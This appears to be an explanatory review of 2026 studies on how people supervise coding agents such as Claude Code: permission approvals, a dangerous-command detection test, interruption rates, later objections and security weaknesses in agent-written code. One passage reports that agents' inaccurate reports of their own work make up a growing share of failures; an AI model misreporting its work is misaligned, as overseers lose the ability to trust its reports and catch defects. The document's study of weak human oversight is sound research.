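Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that a research company ran for Anthropic. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced the command in one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

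Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated replacement for manual approval, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People who approve quickly also get through more requests, which could explain part of the decline. Even so, the figures measure detection directly, and the detection rate is very low.

The approval rate in ordinary use is much harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. So when most requests are harmless, we can learn almost nothing from the approval rate about how carefully users review them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a person can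 reject a plan simply because they want something different.

People may also keep approving because of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that this matters for tools that use past approvals to decide which permissions to grant in future. Such a tool could treat a tired programmer's approvals as evidence of trust.

Approval and interruption rates can lead to opposite conclusions about how closely experienced users supervise a coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% among new users.

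Anthropic thinks the programmers have changed strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people also have more chances to interrupt an agent that doesn't stop for approval. An interruption also doesn't always mean that someone caught an error. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

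Many objections also come after the agent has finished. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In 45.7% of turns, they objected afterwards, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine in ten of these objections.

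In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the final code, users kept 65% of what it produced, compared with 56% in sessions where both wrote code. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean the agent's code was better or that users checked it less carefully. Code from the sessions where the agent wrote nearly everything had about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line as code people wrote themselves. This makes it more likely that users checked less carefully, although an automated scanner counted the weaknesses and the projects may have differed.

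Logs of approvals and interruptions also leave out much of supervision. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. A developer who has restricted an agent to a few harmless files may have good reason to approve everything it does there.

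Silent defects are harder still to find in such records. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and counted a failure only when the developer visibly objected. The overall failure rate fell over time, while agents' inaccurate reports of their own work made up a growing share of the failures. The fall could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that developers notice fewer of them. If a programmer accepted the code that ignored refunds without objecting, the study would not have counted the defect.
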